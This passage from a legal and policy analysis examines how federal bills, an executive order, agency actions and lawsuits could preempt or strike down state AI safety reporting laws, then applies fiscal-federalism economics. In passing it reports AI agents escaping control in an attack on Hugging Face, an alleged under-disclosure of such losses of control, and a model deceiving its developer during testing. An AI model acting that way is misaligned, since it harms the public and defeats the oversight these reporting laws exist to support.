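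The new preemption clause replaced the test about model development with a list of subjects. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The auditing category includes any state requirement to register or obtain approval in connection with catastrophic risk.

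The bill separately preserves states' power to enforce generally applicable laws, regulate the companies and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies. State laws regulating users may not impose substantive obligations on developers over how they train, evaluate or release a model, but the provision on minors has no such condition. A state could therefore require safer chatbots for children even if a developer had to retrain its model to comply, which removes Bullock's main doubt about those laws.

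The clause goes furthest beyond the bill's own duties in incident reporting. The federal reporting duty applies only to frontier developers and to four kinds of critical safety incident. The clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", and it defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns one. Section 9(b) could therefore block a state law requiring companies with smaller models to report stolen weights, even though no federal rule would require those companies to report. The paragraph's heading refers to "Frontier AI", and a state could argue that this narrows the clause, but a heading is weak evidence against the text beneath it. The section therefore doesn't match preemption to federal duties one to one, although the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan described it as matching preemption to the functions that the act occupies.

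Courts would also have to decide what "new" means. The clause might bar only obligations that states create after the federal act passes. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would then remain in force, but no state could add further obligations. This reading follows the ordinary meaning of "new", and the ban on enforcement would still have an effect, since it would stop states from enforcing laws they adopted later.

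Alternatively, an obligation might count as new if federal law does not already impose it. States could then keep duties that copy the federal ones, as the Supreme Court has allowed under some clauses that bar requirements "in addition to" federal law. Older state duties that went further than federal law would be preempted. Even a duplicate duty might be preempted, because a developer could argue that filing with California as well as with the federal government is an additional obligation.

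The sponsors seem to have intended to displace the existing laws. Trahan's office wrote in July that the clause was "aimed at" state frontier statutes and gave the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. If "new" covered only later laws, the clause would not apply to any of the three. But judges start with the enacted text, and many give little weight to a sponsor's summary. California would have a serious argument that "new" excludes its law, even if the sponsors intended otherwise.

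The word "substantive" should be easier to interpret. It more plausibly protects a state's enforcement procedures and remedies for existing duties than the reporting duties themselves. A state might argue that filing a report is a procedural duty and so falls outside the clause, but that would leave the clause almost nothing to displace, since all of its subjects are forms of disclosure, auditing and reporting.

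Section 9 of the July bill, H.R. 9925, sets no expiry date for preemption, and the July summary does not describe one. The bill would preempt fewer state laws than the June draft, but states would recover their authority only if Congress passed another law. Under the June draft, they would have recovered it if Congress did nothing. The lack of an expiry date is a considerable drawback in a field that changes this quickly, even though the clause is narrower.

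Section 9 has no delayed start either, so it would apply from the day the act became law. But large developers would have at least a year to publish a safety framework, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up the channel for incident reports. If "new" covered existing state laws, the act could preempt them months before their federal replacements took effect. A drafter could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

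The states would have received substantial federal requirements in exchange. H.R. 9925 requires incident reports within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois do, and defines an incident more broadly than they do. A developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. The OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might have qualified as a loss of control under that definition. The Commerce Department would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, a power that California's law does not give state officials.

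The opt-in for state attorneys general would depend on federal officials. The bill provides for it "pursuant to" regulations that the Commerce Department "may" issue, with no deadline, so a department unfriendly to state enforcement could delay them. If the U.S. attorney general sued a developer over a violation, a state's case over the same violation would have to pause until the federal case ended.

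Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to both the preemption and the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations. The narrower clause would leave the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 and the Illinois law in place, because protecting employees from retaliation is not among its three subjects.

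### Two floors

The revised FRONTIER Act that Trahan summarized on November 19, 2026 would turn Section 9(b) into a floor, allowing more protective state laws but still displacing weaker ones. Trahan had not released the full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so there is no operative clause to interpret yet. The summary also does not cover the common case of a state law exactly as strict as the federal one.

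*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would preempt only less strict state laws. If so, an equally strict state law would stand. The revision would also broaden the duty to report incidents. New disclosure and audit rules would apply to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to develop the next generation of AI with few people involved.

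Because this floor removes weaker state laws, it could displace part of SB 53. California gives developers 15 days to report ordinary incidents, and its definition of an incident usually requires an injury. The July bill set a 72-hour deadline and required no injury for a theft of weights or a loss of control. If the revision kept those terms, California's reporting duty would probably be the weaker one. Developers would then report more events, and report them sooner, but to the Commerce Department, and California would have to opt in to see the reports. The state could avoid displacement by adopting the 48-hour deadline and wider definition that its expert panel recommended in November.

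On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and give the government emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs, a California Democrat, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" that would let states adopt stronger protections (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

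A discussion draft followed in early December. Hashim and colleagues judged it the strongest of the three frontier bills because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so state reporting laws would matter most during that period.

### Four state laws under four clauses

The table applies four of these proposals to four state laws. The chatbot law is like Idaho's, with rules for services that minors use. The last is a hypothetical state law, passed in 2027, that requires frontier developers to report within 24 hours any near miss that could have led to a catastrophe but did no harm. The entries assume that each federal proposal has become law and that courts have upheld it.

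| State law | Moratorium, 2025 | June 2026 draft | Section 9(b), July 2026 | Trahan's floor, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Falls for ten years | Mostly falls for three years | Reporting duties probably fall permanently; whistleblower protections survive | Stricter duties survive; the 15-day incident rule probably falls |
| AB 2013 (training data) | Falls for ten years | Falls for three years, at least in part | Survives | Survives |
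| Chatbot law protecting minors | Falls for ten years | Probably survives | Survives | Survives if the revision keeps July's savings clauses |
| 24-hour near-miss law | Falls until 2035 | Falls for events before release; may survive for later ones | Falls permanently | Probably survives |

The June clause reached AB 2013 because documenting training data concerns how a developer builds a model. The July text, in Section 9(b), covers disclosures about training only where they relate to catastrophic risk, while AB 2013 applies to training data in general. A developer might argue that some of this information bears on catastrophic risk, for example if a model had trained on data about dangerous viruses, but that would be a weak basis for displacing the whole statute.

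The near-miss law is the hardest to defend under Section 9(b) because both its date and its content are new. The incident-reporting area also covers events that merely "bear on the potential" for catastrophic harm, which is close to a definition of a near miss. Defenders of SB 53 could at least argue that it came first. The July clause would therefore have most affected later improvements to state law, including any that California makes in response to the Hugging Face attack.

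The near-miss law should count as more protective under Trahan's floor because it requires developers to report more and gives them less time to do it. A developer could still dispute this if the state law were weaker in another respect, such as its penalties, and the final text told courts to compare the laws as a whole.

### Where the bills stand after the election

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Their victory makes a federal ceiling much less likely than it was in June, but Democrats cannot enact a floor alone. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a Senate filibuster, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a presidential veto. H.R. 9925 will expire with the current Congress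 in January, so its supporters would have to reintroduce any version of it.

Proposals for broader preemption continue. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, roughly the three subjects in Section 9(b). The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast noted that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate is poor evidence about reporting laws in particular, which apply to only a few companies.

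Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the third frontier bill that Hashim and colleagues compared, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the other two, it would leave stronger state laws in place. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy.

Obernolte supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill before Trahan agreed, according to Bullock. In September 2026 he still hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and said the whole package could be ready for a floor vote in December. He has not endorsed Trahan's revision. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him, though she has said the two are still talking.

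## Can courts or federal agencies block state reporting laws without Congress?

A court can strike down a state reporting law that violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. A federal agency can override one only with power from Congress, and Congress has probably not given any agency that power over AI developers. By early December 2026, no court or agency had blocked the frontier reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. But the Trump administration has tried several ways to block state AI regulation since the Senate rejected the moratorium, and xAI has sued three states over AI laws other than these. The free-speech argument in those suits is the most serious threat to reporting laws, and Congress could not remove that threat by passing its own reporting law.

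### Executive Order 14365

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national reporting standard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, was to explain when its statute overrides state laws that alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

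The order targeted reporting laws from the start by requiring Commerce's list to include state laws that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It also directed White House advisers to draft preemption legislation with exceptions for state laws on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI, but it did not list safety reporting as an exception.

The order does not displace any state law by itself. It is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress authorized, the law firm Ropes & Gray explains, so companies must keep obeying state AI laws until a court invalidates them. According to the order itself, no national standard exists yet, which makes it harder to argue that state laws conflict with one.

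Commerce missed its deadline of March 11, 2026. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors free markets, reported in June that only the Justice Department had met its own. The delay matters because the FCC's task and the order's main funding penalty both depend on Commerce's list.

The funding penalty applies to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays states to extend internet service to places that lack it. Under section 5, a state with a listed law would lose, as far as federal law allows, its "non-deployment" money, the part not needed for building networks. Other agencies must consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that had already passed an offending law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

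These conditions rest on the spending power, which belongs to Congress, so an agency can attach only the conditions that the grant statute allows. Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), a condition must also be clear and related to the purpose of the spending. The connection between rural broadband and a report of stolen model weights is weak. The order's rationale is that fragmented AI regulation threatens the growth of applications that need fast networks. Even if the condition were lawful, California could give up the money and keep SB 53, and developers would still have to report.

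### Could the FCC set a national reporting standard?

Section 6 is the only part of the order that could produce a federal reporting rule. It directs the FCC's chairman to open a proceeding, within 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, on whether to adopt a national standard for what companies must report and disclose about AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws.

FCC Chairman Brendan Carr told a Senate committee on December 17, 2025 that the agency would open the proceeding and was "open-minded" about the result, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the FCC had opened it.

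The FCC's clearest power to preempt comes from section 253 of the Communications Act, which lets the agency override a state law that prohibits a company, outright or in effect, from providing a telecommunications service. In September 2025, before the order, the FCC had asked the public whether state AI laws were having this effect on wireline telephone and data services. Some industry groups supported preemption.

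Twenty-three attorneys general replied in December 2025 that the FCC should "stand down" and let Congress decide. According to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*, they described AI as a broad, undefined term covering many information services, a legal category outside the FCC's jurisdiction. They also listed typical state AI laws, on subjects such as deepfakes, scams and rent-setting software, and said that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks. The group included the attorneys general of two Republican-led states, Tennessee and Utah. Colorado's Phil Weiser, who led the letter, threatened to sue over the executive order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*.

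The attorneys general have the better argument, at least on reporting laws. Section 253 might apply if a state forbade telephone companies to use AI to run their networks, but a law that requires OpenAI to publish a safety framework does not stop anyone from offering telephone service. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, told the same Senate committee that the FCC had "very dubious authority" here, since the Communications Act does not mention AI. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality rules after disclaiming its own authority to regulate broadband in that way. The FCC would face the same problem with state AI laws if it has no power to regulate AI developers.

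Even if the FCC adopted a standard and courts upheld it, stricter state deadlines might not conflict with it. To displace them, the commission would probably have to declare its standard a ceiling and then defend its power to set one.

### The FTC's proposed statement

The FTC published its proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, in July 2026, almost four months late. It relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. The agency argues that consumers expect AI systems to aim for accuracy, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model toward an ideological goal. A state law that required such steering would therefore require conduct that federal law prohibits.

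The FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination as its example when it announced the proposal, and called such a law "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Westword's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the provision. Comments closed on July 31, and no final version had appeared by early December.

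The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) objected that a policy statement is not the proper way to preempt state law. A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use its existing power and does not create legal duties that a state law could contradict. Courts decide whether laws conflict by comparing a particular state law with the federal one. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court declined to defer to an agency's mere assertion that state law obstructed its goals.

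Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argued that the FTC would need a formal rule to preempt state AI laws. The agency would have to follow both the ordinary procedures for federal regulations and the slower ones that Congress imposed on it in the Magnuson-Moss Act. Even then, states could point out that they have long enforced their own consumer laws alongside section 5, often in cooperation with the FTC.

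The FTC's theory fits reporting laws poorly because a developer can comply with SB 53 without changing any answer its model gives. Noah Kenney, a consultant who commented on the proposal, said its real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption", according to Westword.

### The suits against Colorado and Minnesota

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the AI Litigation Task Force in a January 9, 2026 memo, according to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* (2026). To block a state law, the task force must persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or a federal statute, because it cannot override the law itself.

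Its first opportunity came in Colorado. In 2024 the state had passed SB 205, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, health care and similar matters. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law would compel speech by forcing it to redesign or retrain Grok, its language model, to express Colorado's view of fairness. It also objected that the law covered any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

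The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It alleged that Colorado violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, both by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues observed in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the department left out the law's interstate effects, although the executive order had listed interstate commerce first among the possible grounds for a lawsuit.

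Three days later, a magistrate judge approved a pause that all sides had requested. Under it, Colorado would not penalize violations that occurred before the court ruled on xAI's request for an injunction or in the 14 days after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). xAI could wait to request the injunction until Colorado had finished writing rules under SB 205 or any replacement.

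The legislature then replaced the law with SB 189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026) reports that the new statute dropped the duty of care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must instead tell people when AI was involved in a decision that went against them. Courts do not normally rule on repealed provisions, so no court decided the speech claim or the equal protection claim. The agreement still lets xAI seek an injunction against the new law within 28 days after Colorado completes its rules, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado's unprecedented AI law can't be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026).

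The litigation put pressure on Colorado but did not establish any legal limit on other states. Colorado also faced other pressure. Legislators had already delayed SB 205 twice, and a working group that Polis convened had spent months on a rewrite.

The Justice Department has since backed xAI in Minnesota too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota's law bans AI tools that create realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. On September 4, a judge refused to block it, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether the speech claim was likely to succeed. xAI appealed the same day (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). Neither the Colorado law nor the Minnesota one resembles a frontier reporting law, so even a federal victory in either case might have had little effect on SB 53.

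### May one state regulate developers in another?

Courts have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly restrict that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that limits state laws burdening interstate commerce, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures, wherever the farm was. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and other farmers alike, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming elsewhere. The Court rejected that rule because many ordinary state laws affect business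 in other states. A company that chooses to sell in a state must normally follow that state's rules on what it sells there.

A challenger can still win by showing that a law discriminates against out-of-state businesses. It can also try to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). The pork producers also failed that test, but the justices in the majority disagreed about why, and four others would have let the claim proceed. A developer could still use *Pike* against a reporting law.

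A dormant Commerce Clause challenge would probably lose. SB 53 does not favor Californian companies, and several of the largest developers it regulates are based there. New York and Illinois regulate mostly out-of-state companies, but their laws would apply equally to a local developer of the same size. The burden is mainly documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, a yearly audit, while the claimed benefit is earlier warning of events that could kill residents. A company can describe its national safety practices to California without changing them elsewhere, which answers the objection it might raise that having one framework for the whole country prevents it from confining its compliance to one state.

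Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, accepts that states may govern how people use AI within their borders, but argues that rules on how companies develop models belong to Congress, because such rules impose one state's preferences on Americans who cannot vote there. As a statement of current law, this is hard to reconcile with *Ross*, in which out-of-state farmers could have made the same complaint about California's voters. The argument is more persuasive as a reason for Congress to legislate, and it is stronger against state laws that require changes to a model than against those that require reports.

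Congress may authorize states to burden interstate commerce if it does so clearly. A federal floor that expressly preserved stricter state reporting laws would therefore leave little room for a dormant Commerce Clause challenge to them.

### Is a reporting duty compelled speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to suppress it. The outcome of a case about a disclosure law depends largely on which of three tests the court applies. The most lenient allows a state to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a company's products or services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for other commercial speech, requires that the law directly advance a substantial public interest. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored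 to it.

Developers are most likely to cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied strict scrutiny and held that this requirement was probably unconstitutional. The court objected to making companies state their views on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the requirement.

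xAI is using the same argument against AB 2013, California's law on training data. The law asks for a high-level account of a model's datasets, such as where they came from, when the company collected them and whether they contain copyrighted material. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and a district judge refused to block the law while the case continued, according to IBTimes UK's *'Strains Credulity'*. The company appealed. As Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains, the district court used intermediate scrutiny, xAI wants strict scrutiny, and California wants the most lenient test. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Intermediate scrutiny would also help companies to some extent, because it would give them stronger grounds for suits that delay new laws. xAI's other two claims, that the law is vague and that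 it destroys the value of trade secrets, are less of a danger to other statutes.

A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and appeared skeptical of xAI, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The judges mentioned the court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not ruled by early December.

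The climate decision, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, was nine days old at the time and is the best available guide to how courts might treat the frontier laws. It concerned two California statutes. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to report on their climate-related financial risks every two years. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), business groups had also argued that the Clean Air Act preempted the laws and that they burdened interstate commerce. The district court dismissed those claims in February 2025, which left the speech claim.

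On November 9, 2026, a divided panel upheld part of the scheme, for reasons set out in National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026). Companies must report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy (Scopes 1 and 2), because these are facts about the company itself that matter to investors. But the panel held that California probably cannot make them report the emissions of their suppliers and customers (Scope 3), because those figures concern other companies' conduct and California had not shown that reporting them reduces emissions. It held that SB 261 probably fails too, because the law compels what National Law Review summarizes as "subjective, forward-looking judgments on a politically contested issue", when the state could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead.

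The ruling was preliminary, and the district court must still decide whether the Scope 3 provisions can be separated from the rest of SB 253. The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due the day after the ruling, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

The table compares the main frontier duties with the disclosures in these cases. The last column gives a judgment about how Ninth Circuit courts would probably respond.

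| Frontier duty | Closest comparison | Strength of a speech challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Weak, since the report concerns events in the company's own operations |
| Publishing a model's uses and restrictions | Training-data summaries under AB 2013 | Weak, unless xAI wins its appeal |
| Publishing a safety framework | Partly Scopes 1 and 2, partly SB 261 | Uncertain |
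| Publishing a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | SB 261 | Strongest |

Much of a safety framework is factual, such as its description of the company's security measures. But setting thresholds for catastrophic risk requires a judgment about dangers that have not occurred. A state could argue that developers choose their own thresholds and need not endorse anyone else's view of AI. That argument might not be enough, because companies would also have written their own risk reports under SB 261.

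California would have a better answer to the suggestion that voluntary disclosure is enough. In its suit over the Hugging Face attack, the state alleges that OpenAI privately admitted losing control of its agents more often than it had publicly disclosed. If California proves this, it will have evidence that voluntary disclosure leaves out what the state wants to know. It could also point out that incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use go to officials, not the public, so the company does not have to publicize an opinion it would rather keep private.

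Ninth Circuit rulings do not bind the federal courts in New York or Illinois. Those courts could rule differently on nearly identical reporting duties, and a disagreement among appeals courts would make Supreme Court review more likely.

A broad First Amendment ruling for a developer would also weaken any federal floor, because the amendment applies to Congress as well as to the states. If California cannot make a company publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act probably cannot either. The FCC standard proposed in the executive order would face the same objection, even though the order criticizes states for compelling disclosure. Congress could reduce the risk by focusing its reporting requirements on the tests a developer has run, the results and the incidents it has observed, and by asking for fewer predictions.

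## Why should it matter whether a risk crosses state lines?

Congress and the states can each require many AI safety reports without violating the Constitution, so choosing between them is largely a policy question. Economists usually start by looking for spillovers, the harms or benefits that one state's activities or laws have for people elsewhere. A state legislature answers to its own voters and has little reason to count effects on anyone else, so states acting separately will tend to require too little protection, or sometimes too much, when spillovers are large. If spillovers are small, a national rule mainly forces the same choice on states whose voters want different things.

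### The decentralization theorem

The economist Wallace Oates gave this argument its standard form in his 1972 book *Fiscal Federalism*. He compared letting each local government choose the amount of a public service that best suits its residents with having a central government provide one uniform amount everywhere. Oates's decentralization theorem holds that if the service has no spillovers and central provision is no cheaper, local choice does at least as well as any uniform amount. Lipatov and Weichenrieder (2016), in *A Decentralization Theorem of Taxation*, call this weak dominance, because the two arrangements tie if every place wants the same amount. If places differ, any uniform amount is wrong for at least one of them.

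The theorem also assumes that local governments choose well for their residents and that the central government cannot vary its rule from place to place. The law professor Richard Revesz defends the second assumption as realistic in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation* (1997). Federal officials could in principle tailor a standard to each region's preferences and costs, but they would need far more information than they have, so they usually write one rule for everybody.

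In *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, Oates (2001) applied the same reasoning to pollution by distinguishing three situations. Let eᵢ be the pollution that state i emits and Qᵢ the quality of its environment.

- Qᵢ = g(eᵢ). Quality depends only on the state's own emissions, as is roughly true of drinking water and refuse. Each state should set its own standard.
- Qᵢ = f(E), where E is the sum of all emissions. A ton has the same effect wherever a factory emits it, as with greenhouse gases. Some places suffer more than others, but no state controls its own environment, so the central government should set the standard. It should keep tightening the standard until the benefit of a little more improvement, added up over everyone in the country, equals the cost.
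- Qᵢ = h(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ). Quality depends on who emits how much and where, as with acid rain. Oates considered this the most common situation and the hardest to regulate.

In this last situation, the central government may need to act, but the best level of environmental quality generally still differs from place to place. Spillovers are therefore a reason for national involvement but not, by themselves, for uniformity. Oates cites simulations by the economists John List and Charles Mason in which separate local standards outperformed a uniform central one even though pollution crossed borders, provided that the places differed significantly and initial pollution was not too high. A larger spillover also does not always strengthen the case for central control. In *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, Koethenbuerger (2008) found that a larger spillover can narrow the gap between central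 and local provision when local governments would have spent more than the central one.

A thief can use a stolen AI model against people in any state, wherever the developer kept it, much as greenhouse gas affects people far from where it was emitted. The software a city uses to schedule trash collection mostly affects that city.

### The matching principle

The legal scholars Henry Butler and Jonathan Macey turned this theory into a rule of thumb in *Externalities and the Matching Principle* (1996). They proposed that the level of government that regulates a pollution source should depend on how large an area the source affects. A town would deal with a nuisance that only its residents notice, and the national government would deal with pollution that travels across the country. Butler and Macey used the principle to argue that the federal government had taken over many environmental problems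 that were local.

The principle is easier to apply than Oates's theorem because it requires only knowing where the effects fall. But it leaves out cost savings and differences in preferences between states. Most activities also affect someone in another state at least slightly, so a legislator must still decide how large a spillover has to be to count.

A legislator must also decide which effects to count. Joshua Sarnoff, one of Revesz's critics, argued that people care about environmental protection in states where they do not live. Revesz accepts that argument for endangered species and exceptional places such as national parks. But if every such concern counted, a fatal accident in Ohio would have a spillover in Oregon because people there were upset by it, and no risk would be local. The test can distinguish local risks from interstate ones only if it counts mostly physical and financial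 harm.

### Three reports and who would require them

Suppose a state is deciding whether to require a developer based there to write a safety report. The report costs 10 units of money to prepare, and for now assume that the state's own residents bear the whole cost. The table shows the results for several kinds of report.

| Report | Worth to home state | Worth to other states | Home state's net gain | Nation's net gain |
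|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly useful to other states | 4 | 36 | −6 | +30 |
| Useful at home and published | 12 | 36 | +2 | +38 |
| Useful at home but confidential to home-state officials | 12 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Purely local, in a state that values it highly | 16 | 0 | +6 | +6 |
| Purely local, in a state that values it little | 4 | 0 | −6 | −6 |

The home state will not require a report that is worth 4 to its residents and costs them 10, even though the country as a whole would gain 30. The other states could pay it to do so, a deal economists call a Coasian bargain, and any payment between 6 and 36 would leave everyone better off. Revesz thinks states are unlikely to strike such deals over air pollution, because each source affects a different group of states and nobody has settled whether the upwind state has a right to pollute. AI reports would also benefit all 49 other states, so each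 would prefer to let the rest pay. A federal requirement gets the report written without a deal.

If the report is worth 12 at home, the state will require it for its own benefit. Once the developer publishes it, officials, researchers and customers in every other state can read it and gain 36 without passing any law. A published report is therefore close to what economists call a public good, because one reader's use leaves no less for the next and the supplier cannot easily exclude anyone. A single large state can supply it to the whole country, so a federal duty to publish the same document would add little.

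A confidential report might be just as useful in other states, but only the officials who receive it can act on it. With these numbers, secrecy cuts the national gain from 38 to 2. A federal office that collected the report and shared it with every state could recover the other 36. An official in Ohio can read the safety framework that California makes a developer publish, but not the incident report that the developer sends to California's Office of Emergency Services. So as long as California keeps its law, a federal requirement could add more for incident reports than for frameworks.

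A single state is an imperfect national supplier even of published reports. California has a little under 12 percent of the country's population. If a report benefited every American equally and Californians bore its whole cost, the state would require it only when the national benefit was more than eight times the cost. For Wyoming, the ratio would be well over 500. A state may also require too little detail. Suppose an extra chapter on test results would cost the state's residents 5 and be worth 3 to them and 20 to people elsewhere. The state would leave it out, and the country would lose a net benefit of 18. Other states would also have no say in whether the supplying state repealed its law, and no power to punish a developer that published something false under it.

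The last two rows of the table illustrate Oates's theorem with a hypothetical report on how well a model works in a state's own benefits offices, which interests nobody in other states. If each state decides for itself, the state that values the report highly requires it and gains 6, while the other does not require it and loses nothing. If Congress requires the report in both states, one gains 6 and the other loses 6, for a net gain of zero. If Congress forbids it in both, neither gains anything. A federal floor would do no better than a uniform requirement here, because the state that does not want the report cannot go below the floor.

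It is hard to tell why 47 states have no frontier reporting law. Some legislatures may think most of the benefit would go to other states, some may be content to read what California already makes companies publish, and some may have voters who do not want such a law. Only the first reason is a strong argument for a federal duty to publish.

### When one state's law costs others money

The table is based on the assumption that the state that writes the rule also bears its cost. That assumption often fails for AI laws. New York and Illinois regulate developers based mostly in other states, and much of the cost of a report falls on those companies' owners, workers and customers elsewhere.

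Suppose a report costs 10, of which the regulating state's residents bear only 1, and is worth 4 to them and 2 to everyone else. The state gains 3 by requiring it, while the country loses 4. This spillover of costs leads to too much regulation, but it can also offset a spillover of benefits. A state whose residents bore only 1 of the cost would require the report that was worth 4 at home and 36 elsewhere, and the country would be better off.

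*Federalism and Environmental Regulation* (Revesz 1997) describes a similar problem with factories. If a factory cannot move and its shareholders live elsewhere, a state can impose overly strict standards that benefit its residents at the shareholders' expense. If the factory can move, competition among states limits this abuse. An AI developer's equivalent of moving is to stop offering its model in the state. A threat to do so is credible against a small state but less so against New York, where a developer would usually lose far more in sales than it would save by not having to file a report.

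### Cost savings and minimum rights

A national rule may also save money through economies of scale. Revesz finds this argument most convincing for the early work of assessing a risk, since fifty states have no reason to investigate separately whether the same chemical causes cancer. The argument is much weaker for deciding how strict the standard should be, because the savings are smaller and a single standard fits some places badly. Oates likewise sees research and technical guidance as basic jobs of a central government.

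For AI, this suggests that a federal office should collect and analyze incident reports. Few people can judge whether a model that deceived its developer during testing was dangerous, and one office could employ them and share their conclusions with every state. Congress could set up that office without overriding any state law.

Another argument for national rules is that a country could guarantee all its citizens a minimum level of protection as a basic right, even when a risk never leaves one state and a national rule produces no savings. Revesz accepts this in principle but doubts that it explains federal environmental law, which limits particular pollutants without accounting for a person's total exposure to danger. A federal AI law based on this argument would have to cover serious local harms, and lawmakers would need to explain why the national guarantee covered dangers from AI but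 not other dangers to the same people.

### Do states race to the bottom?

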